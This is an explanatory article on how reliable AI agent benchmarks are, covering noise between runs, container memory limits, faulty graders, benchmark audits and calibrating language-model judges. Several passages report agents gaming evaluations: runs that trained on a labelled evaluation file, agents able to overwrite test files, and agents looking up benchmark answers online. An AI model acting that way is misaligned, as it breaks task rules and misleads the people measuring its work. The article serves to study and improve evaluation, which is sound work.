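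These three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Hu and colleagues tested stronger agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. Each agent ran three times on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and three times on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The noise floors ranged from 0.87 points, for Claude Code on the Verified tasks, to 4.00 points, for MiniMax-M3 on the Pro tasks. On the Verified tasks, MiniMax-M3 scored 78.0% in its first run and 71.5% in its second, even though the agent was unchanged and the temperature was 0.

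Some of these figures are much worse than the earlier ones, mostly because the task sets were smaller. The noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With the same mix of difficulty, these agents would have noise floors of about 0.6 to 2.1 points on 500 tasks, close to the 0.7 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The scores of better models are not clearly more repeatable.

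Hu and colleagues used the noise floors to decide which effects of their modifications to believe. If s is the noise floor from three runs of the original agent, and the modified agent ran R times, they called a difference robust when it was at least

1.645 × s × √(1/R + 1/3)

For a single run, the threshold is 1.90 × s, or 1.65 points for Claude Code on the Verified tasks and 7.6 points for MiniMax-M3 on the Pro tasks. If s were known exactly, a modification with no effect would exceed the threshold about 10% of the time, counting gains and losses together. But three runs give only a rough estimate of s, which raises the rate to about 24%. To keep it at 10%, the threshold would have to be about 3.4 × s. The rule is still much better than ignoring the noise, but a result just above the threshold is weak evidence that the modification had an effect.

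An agent's overall score can also stay steady while its results on single tasks vary. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combines 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one relaxed and one irritable, for 32 test points. The test's quality index averages six measures: five scores from a judge and the share of test points that pass programmed checks. Five runs of one agent, built on the open model GLM-5.1, gave an average index of 67.3 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet the agent passed the programmed checks in all five runs on 15 of the 32 test points, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

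If the test points vary independently, these counts imply a noise floor of about 6 points for the pass rate alone. The pass rate makes up only a sixth of the index, so averaging removes most of that variation, but Podivilov and colleagues still traced 60.5% of the index's variance to the pass rate. Developers who use the index to catch faults in new versions can rely on the total more than on any one test point, since half of the test points can change from pass to fail without any fault.

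### When a ranking survives the noise

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time they saved. In the first version of the benchmark, eight agents each ran three times. An agent's result on a given task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between runs, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. A reduction of roughly this size is expected, because averaging 32 independent results divides the standard deviation by √32, or about 5.7.

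The ranking changed little across the three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last each time, and only two or three of the 28 pairs swapped places between any two rounds. The agents' average scores ranged from 11.8% to 35.8%, so most gaps between agents were much larger than the noise. The swaps were between agents next to each other in the ranking, such as two that averaged 26.2% and 25.6%.

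So a ranking survives when the gaps between agents are large compared with the noise floor of the overall score. Large swings on single tasks matter only if there are too few tasks to average them out. If two agents have the same noise floor and their scores are normally distributed, the chance that the worse one comes out ahead is:

| True gap | One run each | Three runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
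| Half the noise floor | 36% | 27% | 13% |
| Equal to the noise floor | 24% | 11% | 1% |
| Twice the noise floor | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Three times the noise floor | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* describes an experiment in which noise between runs made the ranking unreliable. Three scaffolds, each with two models, tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and each of the six combinations ran 52 times. This was the only task, so the researchers could not reduce the noise by averaging across tasks. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When the researchers compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. The table predicts about the same range for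 gaps of half the noise floor or less.

Other benchmarks fall between these two. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine agents three times on 65 tasks and found standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.9 points. Each agent scored zero in some runs and above zero in others on 23% to 51% of the tasks, and a single run could reverse the ranking. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications that change over time, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the order of the two isn't meaningful. Gaps of 0.05 or more separated the stronger and weaker tiers of models. Leaderboards can often separate tiers reliably even when they can't reliably rank the models within a tier.

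Repeated runs do not always show which agent is better. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.9% and 34.4% over ten runs each in R2E-Gym at their suggested temperatures. The 0.5-point gap has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the order of the two remains unclear.

Differences between reruns also include any noise from the grader. To measure this noise, Liu and colleagues regraded finished programs in a later version of their benchmark, without rerunning the agents. GPT-6 Astra's score varied by 1.45 points between gradings, compared with 2.48 points between full runs. This suggests the grading produced about a third of the variance and the agent produced the rest, although three runs are too few for a precise split. Most programs had steady timings, but 10 of 173 changed between correct and incorrect. In seven of these, the program's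 numerical error exceeded the allowed limit in one grading but not in the other.

### Comparing an agent with itself

An evaluator can check a comparison method by applying it to a case where the right answer is "no difference". In a *split-half control*, the evaluator randomly divides repeated runs of one agent into two groups, treats the groups as if they came from different agents, and applies the usual test. Any difference the test finds is a false alarm, and repeating this with many random splits shows how often false alarms occur. Companies that test changes to websites call this an A/A test.

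Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used this control in a study of how agents work. They took 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had nearly equal scores, and compared them on six measures, such as the number of actions and how often the agent ran tests. For the control, they split four of each agent's five runs on every task into two halves, using 100 random splits per agent.

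| Measures that appear to differ | Same agent, split in half | Two different agents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The measures that Badertdinov and Golubev report separately each had a false alarm rate of about 6%, close to the intended 5%. But a false alarm is more likely on at least one of six measures than on any single measure, so a difference on only one is weak evidence. Differences on three or more are much stronger evidence, because they were rare in the control and appeared in almost every real pair.

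Developers can use the same control for scores. With ten runs of one agent, they can repeatedly split the runs at random into two groups of five and count how often their test reports a difference between the groups. If a test meant to have a 5% error rate reports a difference in 20% of splits, something is wrong with it, perhaps because it treats repeated attempts at one task as separate tasks.

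The control captures only the effects of conditions that varied between the runs. If all ten runs took place in one night on the same machines, anything unusual about that night would affect both halves, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### Changing only the container's resources

Anthropic's engineers found a large effect of this kind when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Container errors were causing as many as 6% of their tasks to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. The cause was how their system enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so even a brief excess ended the attempt. The leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks.

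Short peaks in memory use are common in this kind of work. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that coding agents use, found that memory use could change by up to 2.9 GB within one second, while the scaffold needed only about 0.2 GB. An agent whose average memory use is far below its limit can therefore still exceed that limit when it starts a large test suite.

Anthropic's engineers then ran the experiment with six resource settings described earlier. Three of the settings show the pattern:

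| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between the second setting and the third, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every prevented error became a success, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from attempts that no longer crashed at the second setting but still lacked the resources to succeed.

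In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. This works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects whether the task favours agents that work economically or agents that use heavy tools well, which are different abilities, though both are reasonable to test.

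On SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources, Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found a smaller gain of 1.54 points. Scores rose steadily with memory, but Anthropic gives no p-value for the gain.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found a similar effect with models from several companies. They ran 13 closed models on the same command-line benchmark, five times with its limits on memory and time and five times without them. Removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. Part of the gain must come from the extra time, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The effect matters when comparing published scores, because most companies in the study reported results with the limits, while the published Qwen scores came from runs without them.

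### Why more runs do not remove a machine effect

Random token choices can help an agent on one run and hurt it on the next, so their effects tend to cancel. Memory limits differ because shutting down a container can turn a success into a failure but almost never the reverse. Even if the timing of memory peaks is random, averaging over many runs does not cancel these losses.

Suppose strict limits lower an agent's score by 2 points compared with the leaderboard's conditions, and its noise floor is 1.5 points. If a single run is used to estimate the leaderboard score, the typical error is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. If the average of nine runs is used, the error is √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.1 points. More runs can't bring the error below 2 points, but they keep narrowing the interval around the average, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

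When two agents run on the same machines, the shift cancels out of the comparison only if both scores fall by the same amount. The score of an agent that installs large packages will fall further than that of one that does not. The evaluator can repeat the comparison under looser limits to see whether the gap changes.

Conditions that vary over time are easier to handle. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days, so that busy and quiet periods average out. *Identical Runs, Different Results* ran every combination of model and scaffold on every machine, so that no combination could benefit from a faster machine. Both methods turn a possible shift into ordinary noise. Neither works for a condition that stays fixed throughout the experiment, such as a memory limit in a settings file.

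For memory, Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify both the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit. The limit should be far enough above the guaranteed amount to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match. The 3-point threshold seems sensible for this benchmark, but the SWE-bench result suggests that the right threshold depends on how demanding the tasks are.

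The service that supplies the model can also cause a lasting shift. Podivilov and colleagues measured a quality index of 67.3 for GLM-5.1 when they hosted it themselves and 60.6 when they reached it through the provider OpenRouter. The gap is about seven times the noise floor, so it is very unlikely to be chance, although they ran the OpenRouter version only once. Another model, Kimi K2.6, came last on their leaderboard with 28.1. They found from the judge's reports that most of its failures came from a fault in how the provider's software handled tool calls. A rerun through the same provider would probably have produced another very low score, and readers might have taken the agreement as proof that the model was weak.

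### Stable scores that are still wrong

An agent that always fails has a noise floor of zero, because its score is the same in every run. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests whether agents can improve code in ways other than changing what it does. In that test, Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0.0 for improvements in all five runs.

High scores can also come from runs that break the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs in the main study broke the rules about data, for example by training on a labelled file that was meant only for evaluation. They included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing all 10 barely changed the averages but lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. More runs would not have solved the problem, and a team that keeps only its best result would have been more likely to choose a program that broke the rules. The researchers found these runs by checking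 the submitted code.

The same experiment also shows that a precise measurement may not generalize. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006, and the main score came from other flights in 2006. The 52 runs of each combination gave a precise estimate of the improvement over the starting program on those 2006 flights, but only a third of that improvement remained when the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from 2007.

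Gupta and colleagues ran every model five times on SWE-bench Pro and found that the public containers still held the projects' later history, including the fixes. They estimate that this inflated the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. Reruns can't reveal the inflation, because the tests accept a copied fix every time. An evaluator can detect such errors only by examining what the grader accepts and rejects.

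## Checking programmed graders with work of known quality

The simplest way to examine a grader is to give it work whose quality the evaluator already knows and see whether the scores follow. No agent has to run, so the check is cheap. Four submissions cover the most common faults:

- an empty one, which should fail;
- a fabricated one, with the right format but invented content, which should also fail;
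- a correct one, which should pass;
- a correct one in an unusual form, such as a patch that fixes the bug in a different way, which should pass too.

Empty and fabricated submissions show whether a grader inflates scores by accepting wrong work, and correct submissions show whether it lowers scores by rejecting right work. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, partly because it proves that the task can be solved. But a reference solution can't replace a correct solution that takes an unusual approach, because benchmark designers often take the tests and the reference solution from the same piece of work, and those tests may reject other correct approaches.

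Some graders do well on these checks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that the grader for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard made no mistakes on 2,000 submissions, five for each of 400 tasks. This benchmark tests whether a model can write a correct call to a piece of software. The grader for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, accepted five correct answers and five reformatted ones and rejected five invented ones, but 15 submissions is a very small test.

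### A grader that never looked at the data

The same researchers found much worse results on ComtradeBench, their own benchmark. The agent must fetch every page of a simulated trade database, retry after temporary faults, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log of its work. A seed, a number that fixes the random choices, determines the data, so the researchers always know the correct records.

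The original grader awards 100 points under six headings, none of which compares the submitted records with the true ones. It scores "correctness" by comparing the number of rows with the number the agent itself declared, and "robustness" by rewarding log entries about retries. The researchers gave the grader three submissions for one task, all with equally tidy descriptions and logs. They also computed each submission's F1, a standard measure that is 1 when the submission contains all the true records and nothing else, and 0 when it contains none of them.

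| Submission | Original grader | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The grader gave the empty file full marks for completeness and robustness. It also made the opposite mistake, lowering the score by 0.398 when the researchers paired correct records with a description that contradicted them.

On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. A better grader would not have separated the models, because they all submitted the same data. They did so because the scaffold's own code did all the difficult work. It retried after faults, moved through the pages, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run.

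### Repairing the grader and the scaffold separately

To separate the two faults, the researchers combined two scaffolds with two graders. In the new scaffold, the model had to do everything itself, including writing out the final records, and the new grader was the F1 score. Seven models attempted a deduplication task with five seeds in each scaffold, and both graders scored every attempt.

| Scaffold | Model | Old grader | New grader |
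|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Each of the seven | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| New | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| New | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| New | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Repairing only the grader left all seven models tied, because their submissions were byte-for-byte identical. Repairing only the scaffold separated the models, but often wrongly. The old grader's scores differed by up to 0.18 between models whose data was equally perfect, and it gave Llama 0.523 for submissions with nothing correct. The effect of the new grader therefore depended on the scaffold. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.013 in the old scaffold and lowered it by 0.214 in the new one.

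Even with both repairs, four models tied for the top score on this task. In a larger experiment with eight models, five tasks and ten seeds, average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

The old grader also gave false support to one of the researchers' preregistered predictions, that faults that get worse during a task harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the old grader, GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with worsening faults (p = 0.034), which met their criterion for confirmation. The difference disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the true data.

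### When a score describes the model

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a condition for reading a score as a fact about the model. Let D_claimed be the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, and D_model the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. Then every claimed decision must belong to the model:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

The models must also make different choices at least sometimes, and those choices must affect the result. Finally, the grader's score must rise whenever the work's true quality does. If the scaffold makes some of the decisions attributed to the model, the benchmark's developers can either let the model make them or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

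A third scaffold shows why the choices have to vary. It left the model only one important decision, whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. In 120 attempts no model skipped a page, so the scores could not show which models decide well, and more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Even when the condition is met, a score can still depend on the scaffold. The new scaffold required the model to write every record in a single submission. On a task with 750 records, the limit on output length capped F1 at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, so the researchers left that task out. Llama's zeros have a similar cause. It collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the records itself, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles faults.

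The two-by-two experiment shows that two faults can hide each other, but not how often this happens. It used one task from ComtradeBench, an artificial benchmark of one kind of work, and the benchmark's makers did the audit themselves. They also classified the graders of nine benchmarks, five of them only by reading the code. ComtradeBench was the only one whose grader checked form alone, and six of the others mainly checked outcomes. Scaffolds may be the more common problem, since changing only the scaffold also reordered the models on τ-bench.

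### Audits of widely used benchmarks

Graders that check outcomes have faults too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist. Seven had faults in how they graded results, and seven had faults in their tasks that let agents succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it.

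In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of the customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues put the share of impossible requests in the retail tasks at 6%. The 2026 audit still found that doing nothing passed 5 of 115 retail tasks.

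τ-bench's grader is otherwise careful. When the ComtradeBench researchers replayed a successful attempt with one wrong database entry, its score fell from 1 to 0. The grader compares the final database correctly, but an unchanged database can't show whether the agent understood the airline's rules. A grader can therefore reject corrupted work and still accept an empty submission, which is why an evaluator should try both.

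Zhu and colleagues measured errors in both directions on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
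| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

They also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and works out its contents from the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This fault inflated scores by 32.5 points.

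The largest manual review of SWE-bench Verified is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report does not mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the report did not specify, and another 5.1% had various other faults.

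The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing the tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It then audited Pro's 731 public tasks, starting from 286 that an automatic filter had flagged. After AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

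Because the Verified audit started from failures, it was likely to find tests that reject correct work and to miss tests that accept wrong work. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, instead collected 11,041 patches that had passed the Verified tests, all by the 30 leading agents, and ran them against stronger tests. A language model wrote some of these tests to cover code that the existing tests did not reach. It wrote others to catch subtly wrong patches, which it had also written and which passed the existing tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by 14.6 points on average.

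Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 new test sets and corrected 53 that depended on details of the original fix. With those 53 tasks left out, the new tests would still have rejected 15% of the patches. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a password to text when it was stored as another type, such as a number. The task asks for a change in how the program passes the password on, and OpenAI's reviewers might well have said that this test checks something the task does not ask for. The estimated fault rate also depends heavily on the method, since an earlier set of added tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same patches.

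AI agents can now audit far more tasks than people can. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that inspected the instructions, environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The auditing agent also needs to be checked against known cases. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly with 91%. The agent also found 14 of the 21 relevant faults in 22 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks for which the maintainers had independently proposed fixes. Because it raises some false alarms and misses some real faults, the true rate could be higher or lower than 25.7%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that found 12 faults in a benchmark of scientific programming, all of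 which the benchmark's authors confirmed. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with this tool cost less than 15 dollars, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip an audit.

The effect of fixing a grader can be measured only if nothing else changes at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The two scores don't show how much of the gain came from fixing the grader.

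Submissions of known quality also can't show how an agent got its answer, because a copied answer is still correct. Evaluators have to read the logs to find that out. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search agents' logs on four benchmarks and found agents that looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found that one τ-bench scaffold contained leaked test data, and excluded its results.

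### Ranking agents with a flawed grader

A common reply is that a flawed grader can still compare agents, because all of them face the same flaws. Suppose that a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong solutions and rejects a share *r* of right ones. An agent with a true success rate of *q* will then score, on average,

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − r − a)

If *a* and *r* are the same for two agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − r − a). The better agent stays ahead as long as *a* and *r* add up to less than 1, so the reply is right about the order in this case. But if the grader accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, and an evaluator with the same noise floor needs about twice as many runs to detect it.

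A grader can rank two versions of an agent in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the old version truly solves 50% of tasks and the new one 53%, and the grader never rejects a correct patch. If it accepts 20% of the old version's incorrect patches but only 10% of the new version's, the old version scores 60.0% and the new one 57.7%.

Grading errors are likely to affect some models more than others. Some tasks written by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models that followed the instructions and favoured models that ignored the stated goal. Tests that require a name not given in the task description favour models that saw the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve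 from their descriptions. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled which version of Django had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

The stronger tests of Yu and colleagues show how much this can affect a leaderboard. These were the top five agents before the change:

| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Rank among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st → 5th |
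| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd → 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd → 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th → 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th → 6th |

The scores fell by 12.0 to 16.6 points, while only 2.4 points had separated the five agents. Some of the reordering may be luck. If every passing patch had independently had the same one-in-five chance of being wrong, the drops would still have had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. So a grader that is equally lenient to all agents on average can still reorder those with close scores. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change, so the broad order survived even though the order near the top changed. *UTBoost* made smaller repairs and had a smaller effect, changing 11 of 45 places on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

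Wang and colleagues recalculated leaderboards without the tasks that their auditing agent had flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed in place. One agent rose eight places and another fell eight, but only 2 points had separated them, so these moves mean little. A result on Terminal-Bench 2 is harder to dismiss. ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 81.8% and 74.7%. Without the flagged tasks, they scored 88.2% and 88.4%, so ForgeCode's entire lead came from tasks with suspected faults. The scores don't show whether ForgeCode earned that lead by coping better with unclear instructions or the faults happened to suit it.

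Equal error rates are more plausible for two versions of one agent than for agents from different companies. They are least plausible when developers have used the grader to choose between versions, since this favours versions that benefit from its mistakes. Evaluators can test whether the rates are equal by checking a random sample of each agent's passes and failures by hand, but small samples reveal only large differences. If they check 50 passes from each agent and about 20% are wrong, the two error rates must differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

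## Calibrating language models that act as judges

A program can check whether tests pass, but not whether an agent explained a refund clearly or wrote a sound report. For such work, evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Like a programmed grader, a judge may accept bad work and reject good work. Its mistakes are harder to trace because they can depend on the length, wording or order of what it reads. Evaluators can still measure these mistakes by having people label a sample of the same work, then use the results to correct the score.

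### Why raw agreement is misleading

Suppose that experts label 100 answers and find 90 right and 10 wrong. A judge accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Evaluators can describe its performance in several ways:

- **Raw agreement** is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts agree, here (88 + 2)/100 = 90%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 88/90 = 98%.
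- **Specificity** is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 2/10 = 20%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers, mainly because most answers are right. The experts accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 96%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04, or 86.8%, and kappa is only 0.24. The judge accepts eight of the ten wrong answers.

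Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct, but 0.59 when 90% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and doesn't depend on that proportion. The judge in the example has a J of 0.80 in both cases.

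*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) used language models to grade, on a four-point scale, how well a coding agent's conclusions were supported by the code it had read. On a sample of 50 conclusions, 98% of the grades were within one point of a human annotator's. But weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was only 0.12, and the correlation was slightly negative. The judges agreed with one another more than with the annotator, so agreement among several judges can't replace human labels.

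*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. It used three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench contains answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

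| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 33.8–41.3 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 8.1–38.5 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 5.8–21.3 |

Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, a judge with 85% raw agreement should have a kappa of about 0.77, but the best judge had 0.51. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties while kappa appears to count them. The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge needs testing on the kind of work it will grade.

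### Repeated judgments and position bias

A judge can repeat its verdicts reliably and still be biased. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also had the largest position bias, at 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Some judges had almost no position bias, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4. None of the 21 judges showed much preference for longer answers, although the test used only one grading prompt.

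Other judges change their verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that task. The medians across tasks were much lower, at 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. At temperature 0, the judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

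These figures probably overstate the random variation in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the changes reflect position bias.

A majority vote reduces random variation. In this experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and it took a vote of 11 to reach 95%. On the less stable tasks, even 50 votes were not enough. Voting doesn't remove a judge's preference for the first answer if the order stays the same, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders. When Yagubyan reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, so evaluators should recalibrate a judge whenever they change its prompt.

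### Drawing a calibration set

The people who label the calibration set should use the same written criteria as the judge but should not see its verdicts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used two expert labellers. The first labelled 320 responses, sampled at random within groups to cover the different models, tasks and kinds of disagreement. The second labelled 100 of those responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

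Developers usually improve a judge's prompt by studying cases that it got wrong. These cases should come from outside the calibration set, which should stay unused until the prompt is final. If developers revise the prompt until the judge gets 50 examples right, it will agree with the labels more often on those 50 than on new work. The highest-scoring of several agent variants looks better than it is for the same reason. If the calibration results lead to another revision, the developers need newly labeled examples.

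The labelled sample should also resemble the work the judge will score. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with a judge. The scorer looked for unsupported claims in models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 was 0.67 on 550 answers chosen to include many difficult ones, but 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288. Samples with many difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but they give the wrong error rates for ordinary work.

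Labeling equal numbers of the judge's passes and failures can also distort the estimated error rates. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so it passes 83% of the answers. If people label 100 passes and 100 failures, about 98 of the passes and 53 of the failures will be right answers. The sensitivity then appears to be 98/151, or 65%. To recover the true figure of 90%, the evaluator has to weight the labels by how common passes and failures are in the full set.

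### Correcting the score

The earlier formula for the score that a flawed grader gives also applies to a judge. Written with sensitivity and specificity, it is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

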